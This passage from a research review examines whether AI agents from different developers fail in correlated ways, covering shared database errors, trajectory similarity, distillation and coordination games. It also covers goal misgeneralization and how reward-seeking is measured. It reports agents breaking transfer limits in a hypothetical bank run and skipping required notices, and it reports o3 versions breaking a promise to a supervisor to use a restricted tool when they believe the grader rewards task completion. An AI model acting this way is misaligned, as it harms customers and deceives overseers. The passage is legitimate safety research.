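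The choice of tasks does not explain all of the difference from SWE-bench. The top two agents there have a failure overlap of 86/122, or 70%. Leaving out the 51 tasks that all of the top ten failed reduces this to 35/71, or 49%, still well above 20%. Shared models and memorized solutions may have raised agreement on SWE-bench, whereas Feng and colleagues checked that nobody had published complete solutions to their tasks. Their sample is also so small that one more joint failure would raise the overlap from 20% to 29%. Each model attempted each task only once in this setting, so the failure overlap between two runs of the same model is unknown.

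### Failing for the same reason

Two agents that fail the same task may have made different mistakes. Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 failed runs in the setting where the simulated user reported faults, and assigned each a main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the same number of tasks, but a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures involved code that would not build or run, while none of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's did. Even on the nine tasks that no model completed, the most common cause accounted for only 32% of failures. In those failures, parts of the program held inconsistent data.

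How similar two failures look also depends on how finely researchers describe them. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,244 failures by agents built from 15 models and seven harnesses, and produced 536 descriptions of specific errors. Agents using models from different developers made some of the same errors. For example, agents using Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8-Max kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file, though that description covered only four failures.

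Failures that look different can also have the same cause. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They inspected the code and found that programs failing different tests often contained the same fault. The models wrote each program in one go rather than working as agents, but with agents too, comparing only which tests they fail can hide a shared mistake.

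### Identical wrong entries in a database

Toloka, which sells evaluations of AI agents, has compared wrong actions in more detail. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) describes its test of 18 models on about 1,000 office tasks, such as handling refunds or requests to a bank's personnel department. Each agent could consult a policy and had to update a simulated company's records. Toloka planned five runs per task and graded 75,172 runs in all, comparing each field of the final database with an expert's answer.

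When models from different developers both failed a task, they had at least one identical wrong field 74% of the time, against 32% for the same two models on unrelated tasks in the same line of business. On a stricter measure, the models' most common error was identical 49% of the time, against 18% for unrelated tasks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports similar results from a later test of 28 models, which shared a wrong field 71% of the time, against 30% for unrelated tasks.

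A company that sells private evaluations benefits from finding failures that public benchmarks miss. This incentive is no reason to reject the result, but at least three causes could produce it without a deep similarity between the models.

Agents may make matching errors partly because the fields have few possible values. Suppose two agents get the same two fields wrong, and each field has three possible values, one of them correct. If the agents pick independently and at random between the two wrong values, they will match on at least one field 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). The comparison with unrelated tasks does not correct for this, because those tasks may involve different fields and different right answers. It does account for habits that the models repeat everywhere, such as leaving a field blank. A better comparison would measure how often two models match after accounting for the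 values available in each field.

Ambiguous policies are another possible cause of the shared errors. If a policy is unclear about whether a refund counts as full or partial, models may agree on a reasonable reading that the expert rejected. Ron and colleagues found something similar when agents wrote the missile program: some of the programs failed because the specification defined an angle ambiguously. Ambiguity would make the errors more excusable, but they would be just as dangerous to the bank. If every agent reads an unclear instruction to keep savings safe as permission to withdraw them, the agents will all withdraw savings at once.

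The expert's answer may also be wrong. An audit by Toloka flagged 187 tasks on which at least 12 models agreed with one another but not with the answer key. More than a third were bank personnel tasks, where the key required agents to close a case but the simulated user did not always send the confirmation they needed. Excluding the flagged tasks raises the share that the best model solved in all five runs from 49.2% to 62.7%.

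We can use those two scores to estimate how much the flagged tasks might matter. Even if the best model never solved a flagged task reliably, these tasks must make up at least 1 − 49.2/62.7 = 21.5% of all tasks. In that case, they are 42% of the tasks it did not solve reliably. If 42% of joint failures were on flagged tasks, and the models always matched there, they would still match in (0.74 − 0.42)/0.58 = 55% of the remaining joint failures, well above 32%. The true share of joint failures on flagged tasks could be higher, because most models fail them.

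The overlap in errors can depend on which tasks Toloka scores, although De la Gueronniere argues that it does not. Removing tasks on which models agree against the key removes many identical errors. But dropping all of these tasks would bias the result against the hypothesis, because models that share a mistake will also agree against a correct key. Experts would need to review the flagged tasks without seeing the models' answers. Until they do, the 74% is good evidence that agents often leave the same wrong record, but weaker evidence that they share a misunderstanding.

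### Which models make the same errors

Some pairs of models made the same error more often than others did, which is hard to explain by a faulty answer key or a small number of possible values. De la Gueronniere measured how often each pair made the same main error, then subtracted the rate expected from each model's general tendency to match others. All 11 pairs of models from the same developer matched more often than expected. The excess was 24 to 33 percentage points for pairs of OpenAI models, 17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and 14 for two Gemini models. Some of the OpenAI pairs were the same model at different reasoning settings, so they should match.

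Models from different developers also made similar errors. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 resembled those of GPT models more than those of the earlier Claude models. The errors of DeepSeek V4, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. After accounting for similar ability, their agreement with these Claude models was about ten points higher than expected. That estimate depends on only two Claude models, and the cause of the higher agreement is unknown. The developers might have trained on Claude's output, or on much of the same data as Anthropic. In Toloka's larger test, 14 of the 28 models had their closest match in a model from a different developer.

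Toloka's tasks were routine office work, so they can't show whether the same pairs of models would match in a crisis or on tasks where breaking a rule would help an agent succeed.

The errors also tended in the same direction. When models got a field about urgency or escalation wrong, 65% of their errors made the situation look calmer, and all 18 models leaned this way. They lowered priorities, failed to flag problems and left out required notices. An agent that skips a notice required by its policy breaks its instructions, so these errors are closer to shared misbehavior than failed software tests are. They do not show that the agents share a goal of avoiding trouble, since misreading the policy would have the same result.

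The choice of tasks may account for some of this lean. If the correct action is usually to raise an alarm, most errors will be failures to raise one. A fair test would include equal numbers of cases where an alarm is required and where it is wrong. If the lean persisted in such a test, it would suggest that agents facing a false report about a bank might be more likely to fail to call a human than to raise the alarm too soon.

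### Unreliable agents with reliable errors

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two runs of the same task by the same agent ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, even when all the tools worked. Agents can make identical errors despite this variation, because chance can decide whether a run fails without changing the error it makes when it fails.

Toloka's data contain many cases of this. De la Gueronniere looked at tasks that a GPT or Claude model solved in some runs but failed at least twice. In 74% of these cases, every failed run had the same wrong value in the same field. Across all 18 models, the figure was 57%. In one task, a guest complained that a rental advertised with three bedrooms had only two. GPT-5.5 paid the same $313 refund in all five runs, but recorded it correctly as a full refund in three and wrongly as a partial refund in two. Both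 failed runs made the same error, but the estimated failure rate of 40% gives an error-incoherence of 60%.

Repeated errors in this example need careful interpretation. If the field accepts only "full" and "partial," there is only one wrong answer, so any two failures must match. The evidence would be stronger if agents repeatedly chose the same wrong value from a long list or typed the same wrong amount into an open field.

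Suppose that agents from two developers each have a 40% chance of making this error, independently of each other. Their outcomes on this task are then uncorrelated. Both succeed 36% of the time and both fail 16% of the time, so their outcomes match 52% of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses would. But whenever both fail, they make the same wrong entry.

In the trap-and-slip model, this would be a trap that catches some runs and not others. Running an agent several times and taking the majority answer helps only if the trap catches fewer than half of the runs. With five runs, a majority vote lowers a 40% error rate to 32% but raises a 60% rate to 68%. In the refund example, a majority vote over the five runs would have given the right answer, although De la Gueronniere writes that retries and majority votes do not fix a stable misconception. A majority vote among agents from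 several developers will also do worse than a single agent if most of them are more likely than not to make the same error.

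## Comparisons of the actions agents take

Agents from different developers often leave the same wrong entry in a database, but the entry doesn't show whether they made the same mistake. One may misread the policy, while another reads it correctly and then calls the wrong tool. This difference affects how a bank can stop agents from emptying accounts. If every agent that does so first opens the same forged notice, the bank can stop them all by getting the notice taken down. If they reach the transfer form in different ways, the bank has to protect the form itself.

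### Ways to compare trajectories

Suppose agent A checks the balance, reads the notice and makes a transfer. Agent B reads the notice, checks the balance, makes a transfer and checks the balance again. The agents used the same set of tools, so they are identical by that measure, but their sequences of actions are quite different. Turning A's sequence into B's takes three changes, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a step. Dividing three by four, the length of the longer sequence, gives an edit distance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

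A graph also shows how information flows through a run. Each tool call is a point, and an arrow joins two calls if the later one uses something the earlier one returned, such as an account number. Two agents that call the same tools in the same order can still have different graphs. For example, one might take the transfer amount from the customer's message and the other from the balance it looked up.

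Sets, sequences and graphs describe what agents happened to do in particular runs. Comparing the probabilities of their actions removes that element of chance. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π_A(a | h) be the probability that agent A takes action a after history h, which is everything that has happened in the run so far. The divergence of B from A is

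KL = E_A [ Σₜ Σₐ π_A(a | hₜ) log( π_A(a | hₜ) / π_B(a | hₜ) ) ],

where E_A is the average over the histories that A reaches in its own runs. The divergence is 0 if both agents have the same probabilities after all of those histories, and every step at which they differ adds to it. Suppose A reads the notice with probability 0.9 and otherwise opens the transfer form, while B is equally likely to do either. With natural logarithms, that step adds 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and twenty such steps add 7.4.

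### Optional steps shared with Claude

Agents can score as similar on any of these measures just because a task requires the same actions. Any agent that cancels a flight, for example, has to call the cancellation tool. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates mandatory tools, which every successful model used on a task, from optional tools, which only some successful models used. The paper compares 18 models with the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 150 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company.

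Their main measure, action graph similarity (AGS), is the average of three scores:

- the share of optional tools that both models use or both skip;
- the similarity of their habits around changes to records, such as checking before and after a change or retrying a tool that returned an error;
- the similarity of the ways they reuse the results of earlier calls.

A separate measure, response pattern similarity (RPS), compares agents' wording. A language model rates how alike two agents sound at matching stages of a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for five of the 18 models.

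| Compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Optional tools | AGS | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 72.3% | 2.75 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on slightly more optional tools than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. In one task, where a customer wanted to exchange an item, Claude and Kimi both began by looking the customer up by email, which the task did not require, while GPT-5 began with a search by name and postal code.

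The percentages are high partly because of how the scores are calculated. If two independent models each use an optional tool 10% of the time, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), nearly always because both skip it. The score for reusing results compares models on three numbers, and the length of the longest chain of linked calls usually outweighs the other two. Two models whose longest chains have lengths four and two can score about 99%, even if one reuses results four times as often as the other. The differences between models are therefore more informative than how high the scores are.

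Yang and colleagues also report that models from the same developer scored 5.9 percentage points higher in AGS than models from different developers. The comparison includes only three pairs, two in one group and one in the other, so it is weak evidence about developers in general.

### Copying through distillation

Developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on Claude's runs, that would explain the resemblance. To test whether distillation produces such a resemblance, Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then measured how its similarity to Claude changed, with DeepSeek R1, which was not involved in the training, as a control.

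| Score | Similarity to Claude, before → after | Similarity to DeepSeek R1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Habits around changes | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| AGS | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.59 |

The student moved towards its teacher and away from the control, so distillation can transfer habits of action. But about two-thirds of its gain in similarity to the teacher came from how it reused results, and there it also moved towards DeepSeek R1. The student's choice of optional tools, the clearest sign of a preference, moved only five points closer to Claude's.

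The evidence that Kimi K2 itself copied Claude is weaker. All eight models that Yang and colleagues compared with both Claude and GPT-5 were closer to Claude, which may only mean that GPT-5 is unusual. DeepSeek R1 was 7.7 points closer to Claude, compared with 5.8 for Kimi, yet it is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cannot have learned from it, though it might have learned from earlier Claude models. Toloka also found that two Kimi models made errors similar to Claude's. Copying could explain both this and Kimi K2's closeness to Claude, but so could similar training tasks.

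If distillation is common, a bank whose customers use agents from five companies may in effect be dealing with fewer than five. A bad habit in one widely copied model could spread to agents sold under other names. But the experiment transferred ordinary customer-service habits, so it doesn't show whether a tendency to exceed a spending limit would pass to a student model as easily.

### Habits that persist across tasks and harnesses

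Yang and colleagues ran their main comparison in one plain harness. In a pilot on 14 tasks, they moved GPT-5 and Claude to OpenHands, which instructs agents to combine actions and use efficient tools. The two models' agreement on optional tools rose from 21% to 76%. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the set of optional tools depends on which models are compared. That probably also explains why 21% is so far below the 71.3% in the earlier table. Still, a shared harness may make agents from different developers act more alike.

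Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tried to separate the model's influence from that of the task and the harness. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 public benchmarks. After discarding unsuitable ones and keeping at most 30 for each combination of model, task category and harness, they had 27,803, from 80 models and 50 harnesses. A language model labeled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels and the agents' wording, the researchers calculated 318 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. For each feature they fitted

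y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e,

where μ is a constant and e is whatever the other terms don't explain. They then subtracted the task and harness effects, α and β.

A feature had to be stable between random halves of a model's runs on a task and separate models in a similar way on different tasks, and the model had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variance. Seventy-nine features met these criteria, 31 of them about actions. The action features formed two groups, which Zhao and colleagues call planful and deliberate. A planful model states its next step almost every time, and a deliberate one analyzes what it has just seen before it acts. The two groups reappeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis without one of the 12 task categories, which is good evidence that the groups don't depend on a particular kind of task.

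Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models. GPT-5.1 was the least, at 2.65 standard deviations below average, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.86 standard deviations above average, closer to Anthropic's recent models. Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), so developers may be converging on a style of work, even if none are copying each other.

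But differences between models accounted for only 10 to 36% of the remaining variance in these action features, so most of it lay between runs of the same model. The language model's labels are also unreliable. When a person labeled 56 of the steps, their agreement with the language model, corrected for chance, was only 0.30, and 0.22 for planning. Some apparent differences in action may therefore be differences in how models describe their actions.

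Agents can also share a style without sharing a plan. Two planful agents will both announce their next step, but one may announce a call to the customer and the other a withdrawal. The method also removes habits on which the models barely differ, and the bank has most reason to fear these. Thirty-nine features passed the first two tests but failed the last for this reason. If every agent failed to check where a notice came from, the last test would exclude that habit too.

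Asking the models about themselves would not have revealed their habits either. Zhao and colleagues compared the six groups of features they found, four of them about wording, with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. So when two agents give the same answer about how they would behave, that is poor evidence that they behave alike.

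### From action probabilities to behavior

Measuring the KL divergence directly takes a lot of compute, because every agent has to run and every other agent has to score its runs. Fujikawa and colleagues tested a shortcut that uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories. For each model, they listed the log-probabilities of taking the recorded action at each step. They then subtracted each model's average from its list and measured the distance between lists.

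The shortcut could fail because agents that act alike after someone else's history may drift into different histories of their own, a problem that also makes imitation learning hard. To check, the researchers measured the divergence directly for eight models. Across the 28 pairs, the shortcut put the divergences in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.95), so it can identify which models are most alike, but its estimates were typically 7.5 times too large.

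They then applied it to 100 models with public weights, using 500 recorded runs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. For each model, they found the five nearest models and compared their runs on new tasks. The next table shows how much closer the neighbors' action sequences were, by edit distance, than those of the remaining models. The unit is the standard deviation across all pairs, so 0 means the neighbors were no more alike than other models.

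| Neighbors compared | Household chores | Text adventures | Function calls | Web forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| From other model families only | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| From other families, adjusted for success rate and size | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Models with similar action probabilities behave alike when they run, even if they come from different families. Much of this resemblance is due to similar ability, since strong models tend to find the same short solutions. After adjustment for ability, models from different families were still clearly similar in the household simulation, where the recorded runs came from, but showed almost no similarity in function calls or web forms. Similarity measured in routine banking tasks might therefore be a poor predictor of how agents would act in a bank run.

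Each model attempted each task only once, so it is also unclear how the similarity between two neighbors compares with the similarity between two runs of one model. The method needs probabilities that most commercial services don't provide, so the study leaves out Claude and the main GPT and Gemini models. Their developers could apply the method themselves by showing every model the same history, ending with the forged notice, and comparing the probabilities of an unauthorized transfer without waiting for one to happen.

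### Acting alike in failed runs

Lee's canonical paths describe only successful runs, but most of the studies here mix successful and failed runs. Yang and colleagues separated the two for only three pairs of models. The table gives those pairs' scores for agreement on optional tools.

| Outcome of the task | Kimi and Claude | GPT-5 and Claude | Kimi and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.661 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
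| Both wrong | 0.355 | 0.258 | 0.387 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.414 | 0.279 | 0.307 |

The scores in each row add up to 1, as they would if a tool counted as optional only when one or two of the three models used it, because exactly one pair would then agree about each tool. The scores would then rank the pairs by similarity without measuring how similar any pair is, and three equally similar pairs would each score 0.333. Kimi and Claude are clearly the most similar pair when the models succeed. When the models fail, the scores are nearly equal, and Kimi agrees with GPT-5 slightly more than with Claude.

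These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' description of the similarity between Kimi and Claude as stable across outcomes. The paper's score for habits around changes supports it better. In failed runs, that score was 0.829 for Kimi and Claude, compared with 0.680 for GPT-5 and Claude and 0.583 for Kimi and GPT-5. Kimi and Claude may therefore respond to trouble in similar ways, such as by retrying the same tool, even when they choose different optional tools. The paper doesn't give the number of failed tasks, so chance could explain some of these differences.

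Fujikawa and colleagues' data also show whether, in reverse, models that act alike fail the same tasks. They adjusted for each model's success rate and each task's difficulty. In the household simulation, models that acted alike were 0.24 standard deviations more similar than other models in which tasks they failed, but only 0.04 more similar if they came from different families. For function calls, models from different families that acted alike were 0.28 standard deviations less similar than other models in which tasks they failed, though this comparison used only 25 tasks. Acting alike and failing the same tasks seem to be loosely connected, so Toloka's agents could have reached their identical wrong entries through different actions.

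None of these studies isolates runs in which an agent broke a rule, so they can't show whether agents that misbehave follow the same plan. A direct study would run agents from several developers many times in the same harness and the same tempting situation. Among the runs with an unauthorized action, it would measure how often two different agents took the same steps towards that action. It would need to compare this rate with the rates for pairs of runs with an unauthorized action by the same agent, and for pairs of runs that failed without breaking a rule.

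### Agents that anticipate one another

In all these comparisons, each agent acts as if it were alone. But in a bank run, savings left in the bank are safe only if most other depositors leave theirs, so an agent told to protect the money has a reason to predict what other agents will do.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how reasons to match or differ affect the similarity of answers. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were told they would earn a reward, either for matching an unseen partner's answer or for differing from it. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

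| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models were much more alike than people to begin with, and without communicating, they adjusted how similar their answers were to suit the reward. Only 5.8% of the models' answers were 1 when any positive number would do, compared with 78.8% when they were rewarded for matching. The comparison with the unrewarded condition is imperfect because only the prompts that mentioned a reward told the models to think thoroughly. But the prompts for matching and differing were otherwise the same, so the gap between them (53% versus 9%) is good evidence that incentives matter.

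The models did worse than people when they had to differ. Their written reasoning showed that they often understood the task and looked for an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike can settle on the same one. An agent that instead picks at random from n equally likely answers matches its partner only 1/n of the time, whatever the partner does. When the researchers told models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, matches fell to 12% between copies and 4% between different models. The models could have differed more often this way, but mostly didn't pick at random unless told to. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

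A benchmark of isolated questions cannot measure this kind of similarity, because it shows only how alike models are when their scores don't depend on each other's answers. In these games, the same models went from matching about half the time to less than a tenth of the time when the reward changed. Benchmarks may still help rank pairs of models by how often they will agree, since pairs that agreed more without a reward also tended to agree more in the other two conditions. But a 60% rate of error agreement could overestimate or underestimate how often agents will act alike when their success depends on one another.

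Both results are worrying for the bank. Agents that expect others to withdraw could converge on withdrawing, and agents that would do better to spread their withdrawals over a week might all pick the same day. These concerns are extrapolated from single answers to harmless questions, given by models released by late 2025. A closer test would give accounts at one simulated bank to agents from several developers and vary how many withdrawals the bank can survive. If agents broke their transfer limits more often when the bank was more fragile, this would suggest that the incentive to act together can also produce shared misbehavior.

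## Training experiments on goals in new situations

Records of agents' actions rarely show whether two agents that break the same rule share a goal. Training experiments can reveal more because researchers choose what to reward and can then change the situation so that each possible goal would lead to a different action.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, an agent that was trained to protect an account's balance above all might respond to news of a bank run by emptying the account quickly and correctly. Its skills still work, but it has the wrong goal. If it had instead filled in the transfer form wrongly, that would be a loss of skill.

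### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent touched the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right end.

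Langosco and colleagues counted failures from lack of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures where it reached the end but missed the coin. In the second kind, the agent had the skill but used it for the wrong goal.

A success rate can hide this difference. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. An agent running to the end of a level will pick up any coin in its path. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is the balance would stay within a transfer limit as long as doing so never put the balance at risk.

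Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent also learned to go to the end of the level. So three separate teams trained agents that learned the same wrong goal, which is some evidence that models from different companies could do the same. But all three teams used the same game, in which the coin's position never varied, so the end of the level was an obvious alternative goal. Companies that train in different environments would leave different things unvaried, and their models could learn different wrong goals.

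The wrong goal was also easy to prevent. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were. Developers could similarly add simulated bank runs to training, though this helps only with events they think of in advance.

### Many goals that fit the same training

In the original training levels, going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. If the training data do not determine the goal, chance or small details of the training might, and this is the main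 reason to expect companies' models to go wrong in different ways.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the random order of the training examples. On new sentences of the same kind, all 100 had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%.

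The researchers then tested the models on unfamiliar sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both sentences contain the same words. On items like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% among models that had performed almost identically on familiar sentences.

However, the result is weaker evidence for scattered errors than it seems. A model that guessed would get some of these items right, so a model that scores 0% must be applying a wrong rule consistently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 models, one that used grammar and one that did something close to comparing the words in the two sentences. Chance decided whether a model learned a shortcut, but the shortcuts seem to have been much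 the same. AI agents from two companies could likewise share a wrong goal, even if nobody could predict which companies' agents would end up with it.

All of this variation is between separately trained models. A company usually trains a model once and runs many copies of it, so all the copies share whatever goal that training produced. Suppose the bank's 10,000 agents use models from five companies, with 2,000 agents each, and each company has a 30% chance of producing a model that prioritizes the balance over the customer's limit. If the five outcomes are independent, there is a 0.24% chance that all five models have this goal (0.3⁵) and an 83% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.7⁵), which would put at least 2,000 agents at risk. If a common feature of the companies' training decides the outcome for all five, there is a 30% chance that all 10,000 agents are at risk.

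*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) found great variety in a much newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Zhong trained it 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most of the prompts asked about the model itself or posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The resulting models included a Party loyalist, one that professed love for the universe and one that produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions identified themselves as Llama 3, and one as the Guardian Angel of China.

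Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates how much companies' models would diverge. Because the model set its own reward, having a small preference early on could lead it to reward that preference more. Companies use outside checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which push separate training runs in the same direction. Even in Zhong's experiment, some outcomes recurred. Many of the trained models claimed to have feelings, although many also tended to answer yes to any question.

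### Why separate training could favor the same goal

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and then use similar reinforcement learning. Some models may also learn from other companies' models. Models from different companies could therefore learn the same goal, out of the many that fit their training. Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalized. If an account balance is salient to every company's model, several models could independently pursue it. But the study compared training histories, not companies, so it does not show that the same features are salient to models from different companies.

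Similar rewards can also spread the same trait through different models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z measures how strongly an attempt at a task shows a trait, w is the weight that training gives the attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The first term, selection, makes a trait more common if it tends to accompany reward. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself (Δz) from one round of training to the next.

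Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts at banking tasks put the balance first, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each attempt's weight in the next round is proportional to its chance of success and the trait does not change, the average weight, w̄, is 0.52. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016, so the trait's share rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or 3.1 percentage points, in one round. After 20 rounds, it reaches 91%. The trait spreads because attempts with it succeed more often, even though nobody rewards the model for putting the balance first.

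To test the equation, the researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked three of its internal features for 20 steps. They held each feature's scores fixed so that only selection could change its average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change varied. This supports the mechanism for simple internal features, though a goal such as protecting balances may be harder to measure.

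By this mechanism, two companies' models will move towards the same unintended trait if attempts with that trait earn more reward in both companies' training. How far they move also depends on how common the trait is at the start. If only 2% of attempts in the banking example had initially put the balance first, the share after 20 rounds would be 44% instead of 91%. If the trait made no difference to success, selection would leave its share unchanged. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines a stronger "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what is already common in a model. Under this effect, similar rewards could produce different goals in models whose earlier training gave them different habits.

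Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning is one such pressure and makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

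A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, divided equally among some number of environments. In each environment, an agent can work in the ordinary way, use a trick that works only there, or use the general strategy of working out what earns reward. At first, it uses the trick in 10% of attempts and the general strategy in 0.01%. Each update multiplies the weights of the general strategy and that environment's trick by 1.05 relative to ordinary work. The general strategy therefore gains from all 200 updates, while each trick gains only from those in its own environment.

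| Environments | Updates in each | Final share of the local trick | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 9% | 60% |
| 100 | 2 | 4% | 63% |

Companies with different training environments would teach their models different tricks, but the general strategy could be the same at all of them. Varied training could therefore replace many different wrong goals with a single shared wrong goal. The result depends on the assumption that the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments, which may not be true of real models.

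Two models can also share a strategy that works everywhere but have different goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motivations that would all do equally well in training, and that nothing sets it apart from the others. For example, one model might want a high score, while another wants training to reinforce its current behavior. The two could act identically throughout training and differently afterward. Varied training may therefore give different companies' models wrong goals from the same family, but not the same goal.

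### Models that follow their graders

Varied training taught the CoinRun agent the right goal because it separated the coin from the end of the level. It is harder to separate doing a task properly from maximizing the score an automated grader gives. If the grader is accurate, both goals earn full marks in every environment, so developers can't tell from the model's behavior during training which goal it has.

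In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For instance, one copy learned that the grader favors a compact way of writing lists in code and that users prefer a longer one, while the other learned the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style they believe the grader favors, they are following the grader's preference over the users'.

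The opposing preferences are essential. If a model learned only that the grader likes compact code, it might infer that users like it too and write it for their sake. As the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains, this inference spoiled an early version of the test. The final version measures

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂,

where R₁ is how often a model writes compact code when it believes the grader favors it, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the users favor it instead. The logit of R is log(R / (1 − R)), which keeps changes comparable when a rate is close to 0 or 1. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

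They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions tended to side with the grader more. Their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed less.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

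| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

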